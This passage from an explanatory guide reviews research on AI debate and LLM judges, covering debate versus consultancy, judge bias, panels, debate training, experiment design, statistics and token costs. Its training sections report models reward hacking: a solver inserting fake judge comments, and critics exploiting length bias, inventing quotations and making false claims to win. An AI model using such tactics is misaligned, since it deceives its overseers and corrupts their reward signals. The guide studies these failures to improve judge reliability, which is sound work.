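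His other objection was to macro-F1, which favours judges that give both verdicts about equally often. A consultant makes the judge say "correct" more often, so debate could score higher even if the judge were guessing in both arrangements. Two results seem to answer this objection. The researchers calculated that judges who guessed, but gave each verdict as often as the real judges did, would score about one point higher with debate on the code problems, compared with the 14 points measured for the larger Qwen pairing. Plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points on the three successful pairings and by about one point on the others.

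Three months before the May paper, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. GPT-5-mini debated before a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B before a Qwen3-4B judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In some conditions, two debaters each proposed a solution, and both solutions could be wrong. On coding problems where both were wrong, the GPT-5-nano judge gave the right verdict in 11% of debates and 62% of consultancies. The judge apparently concluded that one of the two models must be right after watching them answer each other's objections.

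A judge in proposer-critic debate doesn't face this problem, because it evaluates a single answer and doesn't have to pick a winner. But debate also did worse than consultancy in most of the February conditions with a single proposer, so the stronger models used in May probably account for some of the improvement.

The February work also found that debaters sometimes disagreed about a solution because the problem itself was faulty. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208, and judges' accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points after they cleaned up the benchmark. A team whose judge does badly should check the benchmark's tests and instructions as well as the judge.

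### Claims that a judge can't work out

Carro and colleagues instead wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. One is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements over three rounds, with 100 words a turn. Neither the debaters nor the judges had a source document. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

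The study collected 507 decisions from people, one each, and more than 75,000 from models. The main result for people comes from one of five groups. Debate raised that group's accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92; p = .028), or from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. A 95% interval around the final figure is roughly 47% to 68%.

The debate group's final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The result is reasonable evidence that people who changed their minds after a debate mostly did so for the better, and weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy.

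Participants' confidence helped to identify the more reliable verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and group-discussion participants, judgments with a confidence rating of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. These high-confidence judgments made up just over a quarter of the total.

Models started from a much higher level. The table covers the five commercial judges and Gemma-3-4B, the open model whose performance fell the most.

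| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not significant at the usual threshold, but consultancy lowered its accuracy by about as much, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and that drop was significant (p = .041). Two other small open models also got worse, though not significantly.

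These scores suggest that most of the facts were in the models' training data but were new to the people. Carro and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for the different results, since debate seems to help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If they are right, the human result should be grouped with the experiments on hidden evidence, and only the model results show how debate affects an informed judge. In those results, debate mostly made little difference.

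### Judges with a belief to defend

Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a starting belief. For a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the instructions might tell the judge that supersonic airliners had existed, which is true, or that they never had. Half the judges got the true belief and half the false one, so accuracy started at around 50%.

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its initial belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges that started with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those that started with the false one. One debater always argues for what the judge already believes, so a judge inclined to keep its belief can find reasons to. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those with the false one. Half of the consultancy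 judges heard only the case against their belief.

Some other models were easier to correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, and its accuracy over both groups rose from 50% to 60%. GPT-4o also gained overall. GPT-5.2 was the only model that had clearly improved without an assigned belief, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 6% when it started with the false one. Results evidently don't carry over from one judge and set-up to another.

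The instructions may explain part of this. They told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about mistaken beliefs that a model has acquired by itself. But the result is a reason to keep assertions about the case, such as "this drug is known to work", out of the judge's instructions.

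### Why one study found gains and the other mostly didn't

The questions differ in whether a judge can check an answer by reasoning. A judge can trace a program on the critic's test input, but it can't deduce what American policy was in the 1970s. If it doesn't already know, it will have trouble telling a true objection from a bluff.

The two studies also differ in whether the critic's position is informative. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, so the judge could learn from its choice whether a stronger model agreed with the answer. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so there was an objection to every statement, true or false, and the objection alone gave the judge no information.

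Debate also had more room to improve accuracy on the logic puzzles than on the factual statements. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles by itself, while its critic solved 63%. On the factual statements, Gemini 3 Flash was already right 93% of the time before any debate.

Debate did not help the smallest judges in either study. Qwen3-4B did no better with it, and Gemma-3-4B did much worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate, because a very weak judge can't assess the arguments and a strong one has little to gain. This is a guess, since neither study varied the gap while keeping everything else the same.

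If the first difference is what matters, debate should help an informed judge more with noticing the dropout table than with deciding what it means. One experiment could test the main explanations together by using the factual statements, letting the critic choose its position in half the debates, and giving half the judges a document to check.

### Panels that all read the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a given text supported a claim, using 1,950 examples from six datasets. All three copies read the same evidence, and there was no separate judge. Ji instructed one copy to look for faults, another to defend the claim, and the third to check it as an expert in the field would. Each copy gave its own verdict, read the others' arguments and could then revise its verdict. A fixed rule combined the final votes.

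Compared with a single GPT-5 mini, the panel was 8.5 points more accurate on claims about subtly edited Wikipedia text, 4.4 points less accurate on scientific claims, and 2 points more accurate on a third dataset. The other three results were inconclusive. The panel and the single judge were different models, so these differences don't measure the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced the single judge with a reasoning model, the panel was slightly less accurate than the judge on the Wikipedia text.

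The panel's second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. The defender and the expert also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. Two votes were enough for a verdict, so they could overrule the fault-finder even when it was right. Rewriting the members' instructions helped only a little, and 49 of 120 test examples stayed wrong under every version.

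Ji concludes that discussion mainly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim. That change helps if the single judge was too strict or too lenient, and hurts if it was about right. Still, the exchange had some value on one dataset, where the panel was right 83.6% of the time when members could read the full previous round and 78.8% when they couldn't.

Panels in the study by Carro and colleagues showed the same weakness. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, members in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for members in the majority. Minority members were no less likely to switch when they were right. Making the panel reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but their members also had different personas, so the mix of models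 may not explain the gain.

A critic built on the same model as the proposer probably shares its blind spots. Elasky and colleagues used only such critics, and their judges also came from the same developer. A critic from another developer might find different flaws.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and none of the tests above involved training. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024, but on stories the judge couldn't read. In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published results for a judge that saw everything except the debaters' private reasoning.

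In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on an LLM judge's verdicts, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

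In debate training, one model learned two roles. It wrote a solution as the solver, then read that solution as the critic and wrote an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and the judge read only the problem and the solution. Another run rewarded answers that matched the answer key, to estimate what a perfect judge could achieve. In the other runs, the researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

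In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, these tricks didn't develop and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

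(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the baseline lost by not having a perfect judge. Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important. A team without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it doesn't know when to stop.

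To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent about half of each batch on training the critic. The solver therefore changed more slowly than in the baseline, which may have delayed its tricks. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held. Training a baseline at the same slower rate would settle the question.

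### Critics that exploit the judge

Adding a critic introduces a second model with an incentive to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Their word limits worked, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

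Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update*, ran into the same problem when they also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting Qwen3 model had nearly mastered the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two studies are more similar than their main results suggest, since critics exploited the judge in both. Other versions of debate may have similar trouble. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to fit the theory, but they describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

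Instructions to be honest did not work for long on the critic at DeepMind. In one version, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end, because every vote for the solver reduced its reward. Instead, it either pointed to steps the solver had in fact skipped or quibbled about the problem's wording.

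The tricks became cruder when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed the critic. A program that checks quotations, like the one in the story experiments, would catch the invented quotations but not the false claims.

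Letting the solver reply to the critic kept this weaker judge's verdicts more accurate than a critique alone did, and the solver was nearly as accurate as under ordinary debate training with the stronger judge. The solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but they seem to have brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic. It learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that knows the answer is thus of limited use if the judge's verdicts are too erratic or too hard to change, which fits the second condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed.

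### What a test without training can't show

A test without training measures verdicts on the answers that models give now, but training changes those answers. Suppose a judge accepts any solution containing the sentence "the judge has confirmed this step", and one solution in 1,000 contains it. A test on 976 problems would include about one such solution, so a critic that exposed the trick every time would change about one verdict, and the researchers would report no effect. But a solver trained on this judge's rewards will use the sentence more and more, until the verdict on nearly every solution depends on the critic's objection.

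A critic can also affect answers without changing any verdicts. If training with the critic teaches the solver to stop writing false steps, the critic then finds few errors. Someone who tested the finished model with and without the critic might see no difference and wrongly conclude that the critic had been useless.

Rebuttals added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, who say this doesn't settle whether rebuttals are valuable in training. But a reply from the solver later helped the weakened judge at DeepMind.

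Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, looked for a way to study these effects with fewer resources. They had a model write several answers and kept the one that did best with the judge, which imitates some of the pressure of training. This made the chosen answers more accurate on code, logic and formal proofs. In some settings, the selection began to favor answers that exploited the judge, and extra rounds of debate reduced the problem.

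They also found that improving the critic along with the solver had no clear benefit over keeping the critic fixed. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. The methods may explain this conflict, because selection can only choose among answers a model already gives, while training can produce new tricks that a fixed critic may not recognise.

A good result with an untrained critic doesn't guarantee a good result after training either. The judges in the May study gained largely by adopting the critic's opinion, which works as long as the critic's stated opinion matches its actual assessment. DeepMind's critic stopped conceding once objections earned more reward. A team that wants to use verdicts as rewards should therefore test its judge again on transcripts from the trained critic, using problems with known answers.

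## Setting up an experiment on judge reliability

A judge's score of 74% after debate can have several explanations. The judge may be good at weighing arguments, the debaters may have made the right answer obvious, or the judge may have already known the answers. A bug in the program that reads the judge's verdicts can also move the score by many points. The experiment has to let the team tell these explanations apart.

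### The procedure

The team should first write down whether it is testing the judge or the protocol, which is the arrangement of speakers, rounds and evidence around the judge. A test of protocols keeps the judge fixed, while a test of judges gives each judge the same transcripts. If both change at once, the team can't tell which one changed the score.

The predictions and the main measure belong in the same document, because a flattering measure is easy to find afterwards. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of checking 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. They fixed six hypotheses and their analysis before the main run, and opened the answer key only after recording every verdict. They used a pilot on 30 other claims to catch failures and estimate costs, and did not use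 its accuracy to decide whether to go ahead.

Each item needs an answer that the team has good reason to trust, and one person's label may not be enough. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's comparisons of paired answers stayed consistent when the order of the answers was switched. In complex tasks, the verdicts for the two orders conflicted on about a third of pairs. For code or arithmetic, it is safer to have a program run the code or check the sum. Khan and colleagues, who used questions about stories, kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

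The right answers should also be balanced. In earlier work by Pavlíček and colleagues, a judge was right on 50 of 100 claims and then on 39 of another 100, while calling every claim refuted would have scored 66 and 60. For the new study, they chose claims so that no constant answer could score above 35%. With two possible answers per item, the team can make each position the right one half the time.

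The next step is to measure blind accuracy, which is the judge's accuracy when it sees neither the source nor any speeches. If guessing scores 50%, a blind score of 52% suggests that the judge can't answer from memory, while 80% means that it has probably seen the material or that the wording reveals the answers. If the blind score is high, it is better to switch to documents that the judge can't have seen, such as recent or invented ones, than to drop the items it got right. The remaining items would include all its unlucky guesses, so the judge would improve on them just by guessing again.

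Allowing a blind judge to answer "not enough information" also lets researchers test whether it reaches verdicts without support. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the relevant evidence with passages on related topics that fact-checkers had written for other claims. The systems they tested still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may rest on real knowledge, so these percentages aren't pure error rates.

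The team then tests both levels of access to the evidence, each with and without a debate, which gives four conditions. The figures here are invented.

| | Blind judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 52% | 88% |
| After debate | 74% | 90% |

In this example, debate adds 22 points when the judge lacks the source and 2 when the judge has it. On their reading tasks, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues ran three of these four cells. They left out the informed judge who also reads a debate, so their results can't show whether debate would have helped a judge who had the article. Both debate cells should use the same transcripts, because otherwise the debaters might happen to argue better in one of them.

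In each debate, one side defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. If the debaters are different models, each item needs two debates with the sides swapped, because some answers are easier to defend than others. If the debaters are two copies of one model, assigning sides at random is enough.

The order of the speakers also needs care. In the 2024 comparison, judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debates than in other protocols. Kenton and colleagues found that running both orders left average accuracy unchanged, so they recommend randomising the order instead. Randomising is enough for measuring average accuracy, but only running both orders shows how often the order decides a verdict. Feng and colleagues ran both orders on 1,120 pairs of answers, and three small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of them. A fixed order is the worst choice. Kenton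 and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, which would make a judge that prefers the first answer look better than it is. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by running both orders.

Finally, the team records the judge's verdict before and after the debate, and saves every raw response. A model judge should give the two verdicts in separate calls. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's score shifts towards an earlier score in the prompt, even when the instructions say to ignore it. The direct-judging cells can supply the "before" verdicts. Human judges remember their first verdict, so some may stick to it to stay consistent.

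### The share of the gap recovered

The three cells without the informed debate judge are enough to calculate the share of the gap recovered, the measure that Khan and colleagues used for their story debates. With the invented figures, it is

(debate − blind) ÷ (informed − blind) = (74 − 52) ÷ (88 − 52) = 22/36, or 61%.

The judge loses 36 points by not having the document, and the debaters win back 22 of them.

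The share is less precise than it looks. With 300 items, an accuracy of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, so the share could lie anywhere from 47% to 75% even if the other two figures were exact. The share becomes almost meaningless when the gap between the blind and informed judges is small. If they score 84% and 88%, a one-point change in accuracy after debate changes the share by 25 percentage points.

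A high share also doesn't mean that debate is the best arrangement. In the example, the judge would still do 14 points better by reading the document itself.

### When unreadable replies become verdicts

Yang and colleagues' audit of judge reliability, published in July 2026, shows why a team needs the raw responses. In its debate experiment, two judges argued about each of 419 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared accuracy after the first round with accuracy at the end.

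Pairing a weak judge with a strong one raised accuracy the most. When the weak judge was Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose by 28.9 to 31.7 points, depending on its partner. Qwen3-4B gained 24.3 points when paired with GLM-5.1. Pairs from the same family and pairs of two strong judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

The shift in the weak judges' verdicts may have come partly from how the program handled unreadable replies, rather than from learning from the strong judges. The program recorded these replies as votes for A in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. The researchers didn't save the replies, so they can't tell how much of the shift came from these substitutions.

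Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when its reply is readable, but 30% of its first-round replies are unreadable and are recorded as A. If A is the right answer half the time, the recorded first-round accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. If every final reply is readable, accuracy rises to 80%. The debate appears to have added nine points, even though the judge hasn't become any better.

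The weak judges may also have adopted their partners' verdicts. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together ended at 89.7%, almost exactly GLM-5.1's own score. Without the replies, nobody can tell the two explanations apart. Yang and colleagues ask that future studies save the raw outputs, each round's verdict, and whether the program could read that verdict.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. The problem disappeared when the researchers forced the judge to put its verdict in a fixed field after its explanation. They now stop a repeat run if more than 1% of replies are unreadable.

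A program can misclassify even a clear reply. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program looked for the word "CORRECT" before it looked for "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, it counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed the error because a very small model had apparently answered every trivia question correctly, which was impossible. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading.

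Refusals need their own category. *JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes a verdict, a refusal and a malformed reply. If one judge refuses the hardest items, its accuracy on the rest isn't comparable with that of a judge that answers everything. *JudgeSense* handles this by comparing judges on the items they all answered and giving a second figure that counts every refusal against the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues counted failed replies as wrong and didn't repeat them. This rule hardly mattered in their experiment because only 25 of 4,500 runs failed, but with a 24% failure rate it could decide the result.

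### What each measure shows

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is easy to understand, but it mixes a judge's ability with its willingness to decide. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims and a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family on only 156. The larger judge scored lower because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. When the larger judge did call a claim supported, refuted or conflicting, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one.

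Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that approves everything. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct. A judge that always says "correct" has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375. A judge that flips a coin has a lower accuracy, 50%, but a higher macro-F1, about 0.49, even though neither judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Julian Michael pointed out this weakness.

The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this. It measures how closely verdicts follow the truth, on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge that guesses has an expected score of 0, however often it says "correct". Kenton and colleagues tracked the coefficient alongside accuracy in their 2026 training experiments.

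Calibration can be measured when the judge gives probabilities. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it gives a verdict with 80% confidence. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability the judge assigns to an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A judge that assigns 90% to the right answer scores 0.01 on that item, and one that assigns it 10% scores 0.81. Calibration alone can mislead, because a judge that assigns 50% every time is perfectly calibrated on balanced pairs but never distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

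Confidence is most useful for deciding which verdicts to check again. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, setting aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the human judges were right on 94% of those.

Counting changes in both directions reveals opposite shifts that an average hides, such as those Carro and colleagues found in judges with true and false starting beliefs. Giving a judge more information can also turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones. In Kumar and colleagues' test on 562 marked errors, a judge with the source found 173 that it had missed without the source, but missed 25 that it had found before.

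Experiments should report raw counts alongside the rates at which debate changes verdicts, because the rates alone can make a net loss look like an improvement. For example, if a judge is right on 440 of 500 items, a debate that corrects a quarter of its 60 errors and reverses 5% of its correct verdicts fixes 15 errors but adds 22.

Some verdicts also change without any new evidence or argument. Pavlíček and colleagues had a judge read the same evidence five times in different orders and took the majority verdict. Compared with a single reading, this changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims. An experiment on debate should therefore include a second reading without a debate, to measure how many verdicts change anyway.

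### A paired test

Suppose the same 500 items go through direct judging and debate. Items that the judge gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't help to show which arrangement is better. McNemar's test uses only the others:

z = (corrections − new errors) ÷ √(corrections + new errors)

If debate made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and z would be above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time.

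With 60 corrections and 40 new errors, z = 20 ÷ √100 = 2.0. With 200 corrections and 180 new errors, z = 20 ÷ √380, or about 1.0. Accuracy rises by four points in both cases, but chance is much more likely to produce a surplus of 20 when 380 verdicts have changed. The first result is still borderline, since the exact version of the test gives p = 0.057. If the true gain is four points, a repeat of that experiment would reach z = 2 only about half the time.

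In two of Pavlíček and colleagues' comparisons, for example, the systems differed by ten claims out of 300, or 3.3 points. One difference came from 17 changes in one direction and 7 in the other, and its 95% interval ran from 0.3 to 6.7 points. The other came from 34 and 24 changes, and its interval of −1.7 to 8.3 points included zero.

The number of changes also determines how many items a team needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference must be at least about

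2.8 × √(share of items that change ÷ number of items)

This rule reproduces the figures in Pavlíček and colleagues' study. If a fifth of the items change, a test with 500 items can reliably detect a difference of 5.6 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,750 items. Running each item in both orders doubles the number of verdicts but not the sample size, because the two verdicts on an item aren't independent. The test should treat them as one result.

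A study with many comparisons can find differences by luck. With 18 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 60%. Yang and colleagues ran 18 comparisons between successive versions of their judges and used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 18, the next below 0.05 ÷ 17, and so on until one fails. Only two of the 18 differences were significant after this correction.

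### Sorting errors by cause

A paired test can show that debate made verdicts worse, but not why. A wrong verdict may come from a weak honest debater, a missing quote or an error by the judge. Correct verdicts can also be misleading about the judge's reliability. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of their judges' correct verdicts may have come from mistakes by the dishonest debater.

Changing one model at a time gives a first idea of which roles most affect the verdict. In the most elaborate system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, some models proposed quotations for and against a claim, and another, the auditor, decided what each quotation showed. A fixed rule then produced the verdict. Swapping the proposing models for larger or smaller ones changed whether the verdict was right on 8% to 10% of the claims, hardly more than rereading the evidence did. Swapping the auditor changed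 it on 19% to 20%. But all the models had read the same evidence, so the proposers would probably matter more if the auditor depended on them for its facts.

To find the cause of a particular error, a reviewer can go down the following table and stop at the first row that fits.

| What the reviewer finds | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The raw reply gives a different verdict from the one on record | The program that reads replies | Fix it and process all the saved replies again |
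| The source doesn't clearly support the official answer | The item | Correct or remove it in all four cells |
| The decisive passage isn't in the transcript | The honest debater's search | Add the passage and ask the judge again |
| The passage is there, but nobody explains why it matters | The honest debater's argument | Add a short explanation and ask again |
| The passage and the explanation are both there | The judge | Swap the speakers, then ask the judge what the passage shows |

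When a reviewer adds the dropout table to the transcript, the other side should get a genuine quotation of the same length. Otherwise, the judge may change its verdict just because one side now has more text. If the verdict is still wrong after the reviewer adds both the table and an explanation, both the judge and the debater failed. If the informed judge's direct verdict on the same item was also wrong, the missing quotation can't fully account for the error.

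Two people should sort the errors separately, without knowing which judge or protocol produced them, and then compare their results. They should also read a sample of correct verdicts, because a judge that often sided with the honest debater for a bad reason may do much worse when the dishonest debater is more skilled.

### Other signs of trouble

Debaters that won't defend a false answer can make a judge look excellent. Developers train most models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that this may handicap the dishonest side. They suggest repeating such experiments with models trained only to be helpful. Michael and colleagues suspect that training for honesty made their AI consultants poor at misleading people.

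A debater may stop defending its assigned answer without openly refusing to. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers worried that both debaters would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned side. A team can check for this drift by showing a reader a few unlabelled speeches and asking which answer each one defends. If debaters have conceded in many transcripts, the team should report accuracy both with and without those debates.

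If the right answer comes first in half the cases but the judge picks the first answer in 65% of them, the order is influencing its verdicts. Balancing the order keeps this position bias from favouring either side on average, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

A surprising result in one cell is worth investigating before anyone interprets it. If the informed judge does badly alone, the answer key may be wrong, or the program may have cut off the end of a long document. If a blind judge does better after debate than the informed judge does alone, the arguments may have been unusually good, or the debaters' instructions may have revealed the correct answer. The team can check the instructions by reading the exact prompts it saved.

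## Why debaters multiply the cost

Providers charge for language models by the token, and they charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. A direct judge reads the trial report once and gives a verdict. In a debate, two other models also read the report, and most of the extra cost comes from their rereading it before every speech. The program has to send the report again each time because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

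### The cost of one item

With R rounds, two debaters make 2R calls before the judge makes one. Let S be the length of the source and L the length of a speech, both in tokens. In the first round each debater reads only the source. In the second it also reads the two speeches from the first round, and in the third it reads four. If the debaters speak simultaneously, together they read 2RS + 2R(R − 1)L tokens. The judge then reads all 2R speeches, which adds 2RL, so

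input tokens = 2R(S + RL)

The trial report is 6,000 tokens long. A debate with three rounds and 150-token speeches uses 6 × (6,000 + 450) = 38,700 input tokens, not counting instructions. An informed direct judge uses 6,000, so debate uses about 6.5 times as many. This budget and the others for the trial report are calculated, not measured in a study.

The judge reads only 900 of those 38,700 tokens, so leaving it out would save about 2% and would probably reduce accuracy. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, found that adding an LLM judge to two advocates improved accuracy on contract questions in all three set-ups they tested.

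With a long source, R rounds of debate use close to 2R times as many tokens as direct judging, and this multiple barely changes as the source gets longer. The multiple is higher for a short source because the speeches make up more of the total. If the debaters and the judge can all read a 300-token mathematics problem, three rounds of debate take 4,800 tokens, which is 16 times as many as direct judging but far fewer than a debate over a long source.

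Several choices change the figure for the trial report. The table expresses each total in tokens at the judge's price.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Multiple of direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| Informed judge, no debate | 6,000 | 1 |
| One round, blind judge | 12,300 | 2.1 |
| Three rounds, blind judge | 38,700 | 6.5 |
| Three rounds, judge also reads the report | 44,700 | 7.5 |
| Three rounds, blind judge, cached report | 11,700 | 2.0 |
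| Three rounds, blind judge, four drafts of each speech | 155,700 | 26 |
| Three rounds, blind judge, debaters at ten times the judge's price | 378,900 | 63 |

With caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when another call starts with the same text. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that storing them is free. The provider then charges for 6,000 tokens of report on the first debater call and the equivalent of 600 on each of the other five. This works only if the report comes before anything that differs between the two debaters. If the prompts open with "You are debater A" and "You are debater B", each debater needs its own stored copy, and the total rises to 17,100. Debaters built on different models can't share a copy.

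With best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N drafts of each speech and another call picks one. The table assumes that each speech takes four separate requests, that the report is charged as input in each one, and that the selector reads only the drafts. If the provider can return four drafts from one request, the multiple falls to about 7, because the extra drafts add mostly output. In the 2024 comparison, choosing the best of four drafts did not clearly improve accuracy.

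Using a more expensive model for the debaters raises the cost the most, because the debaters do nearly all the reading. That model could instead judge the report directly for the equivalent of 60,000 tokens. Having it debate in front of a cheap judge costs more than six times as much.

Models that reason privately before they answer also produce a lot of output that nobody else reads. Suppose every call includes 2,000 tokens of private reasoning and output costs five times as much as input. A three-round debate then costs as much as about 113,000 input tokens, and direct judging as much as about 16,000. Both cost considerably more than they would without the reasoning, but debate is still about 7 times as expensive. Caching helps less here because it reduces only the cost of reading, so the multiple falls only to 5.4.

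### Several judges, one transcript

Several judges can read the same static transcript, so the debate only has to be run once. If five blind judges read the same debate about the trial report, the total is 37,800 + 5 × 900 = 42,300 tokens. Five informed judges working directly need 30,000, so debate now uses 1.4 times as many tokens. With eight judges, debate uses slightly fewer tokens, 45,000 against 48,000, because each extra judge reads a short transcript instead of the whole report. This reduction depends on keeping the judges blind. If five judges read both the report and the transcript, the total is 72,300 tokens, or 2.4 times as many as direct judging.

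The same transcript can also be used for both speaking orders, as Khan and colleagues did. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order. For one judge and the trial report, reusing the transcript brings the total to 39,600 tokens, while generating new debates brings it to 77,400.

Interactive judging removes the saving from sharing one debate among judges. When a judge asks questions between rounds, the next speeches depend on those questions, so each judge needs its own debate. Five judges then need at least 193,500 tokens, which brings the multiple back to 6.5 even without counting the questions.

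*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more than 75,000 model decisions based on only 200 debate transcripts, counting both orders, along with the consultancies. Reusing transcripts makes it less expensive to compare judges, but it doesn't produce more debates. If debater B overlooks the dropout table, every judge that reads the transcript misses it too.

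Extra judges also do not necessarily give better verdicts. In the same study, no method of combining three to seven LLM judges significantly improved their accuracy. However, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028).

### The bill for a whole experiment

Suppose a team wants four judges to give verdicts on 500 items in both orders, and each item is as long as the trial report. Direct judging takes 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 calls.

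For debate, the team tries three debater models, each arguing against a copy of itself. This produces 1,500 debates with six speeches each, or 9,000 debater calls. Four judges each read every debate in both orders, which adds 12,000 judge calls, for a total of 21,000 calls.

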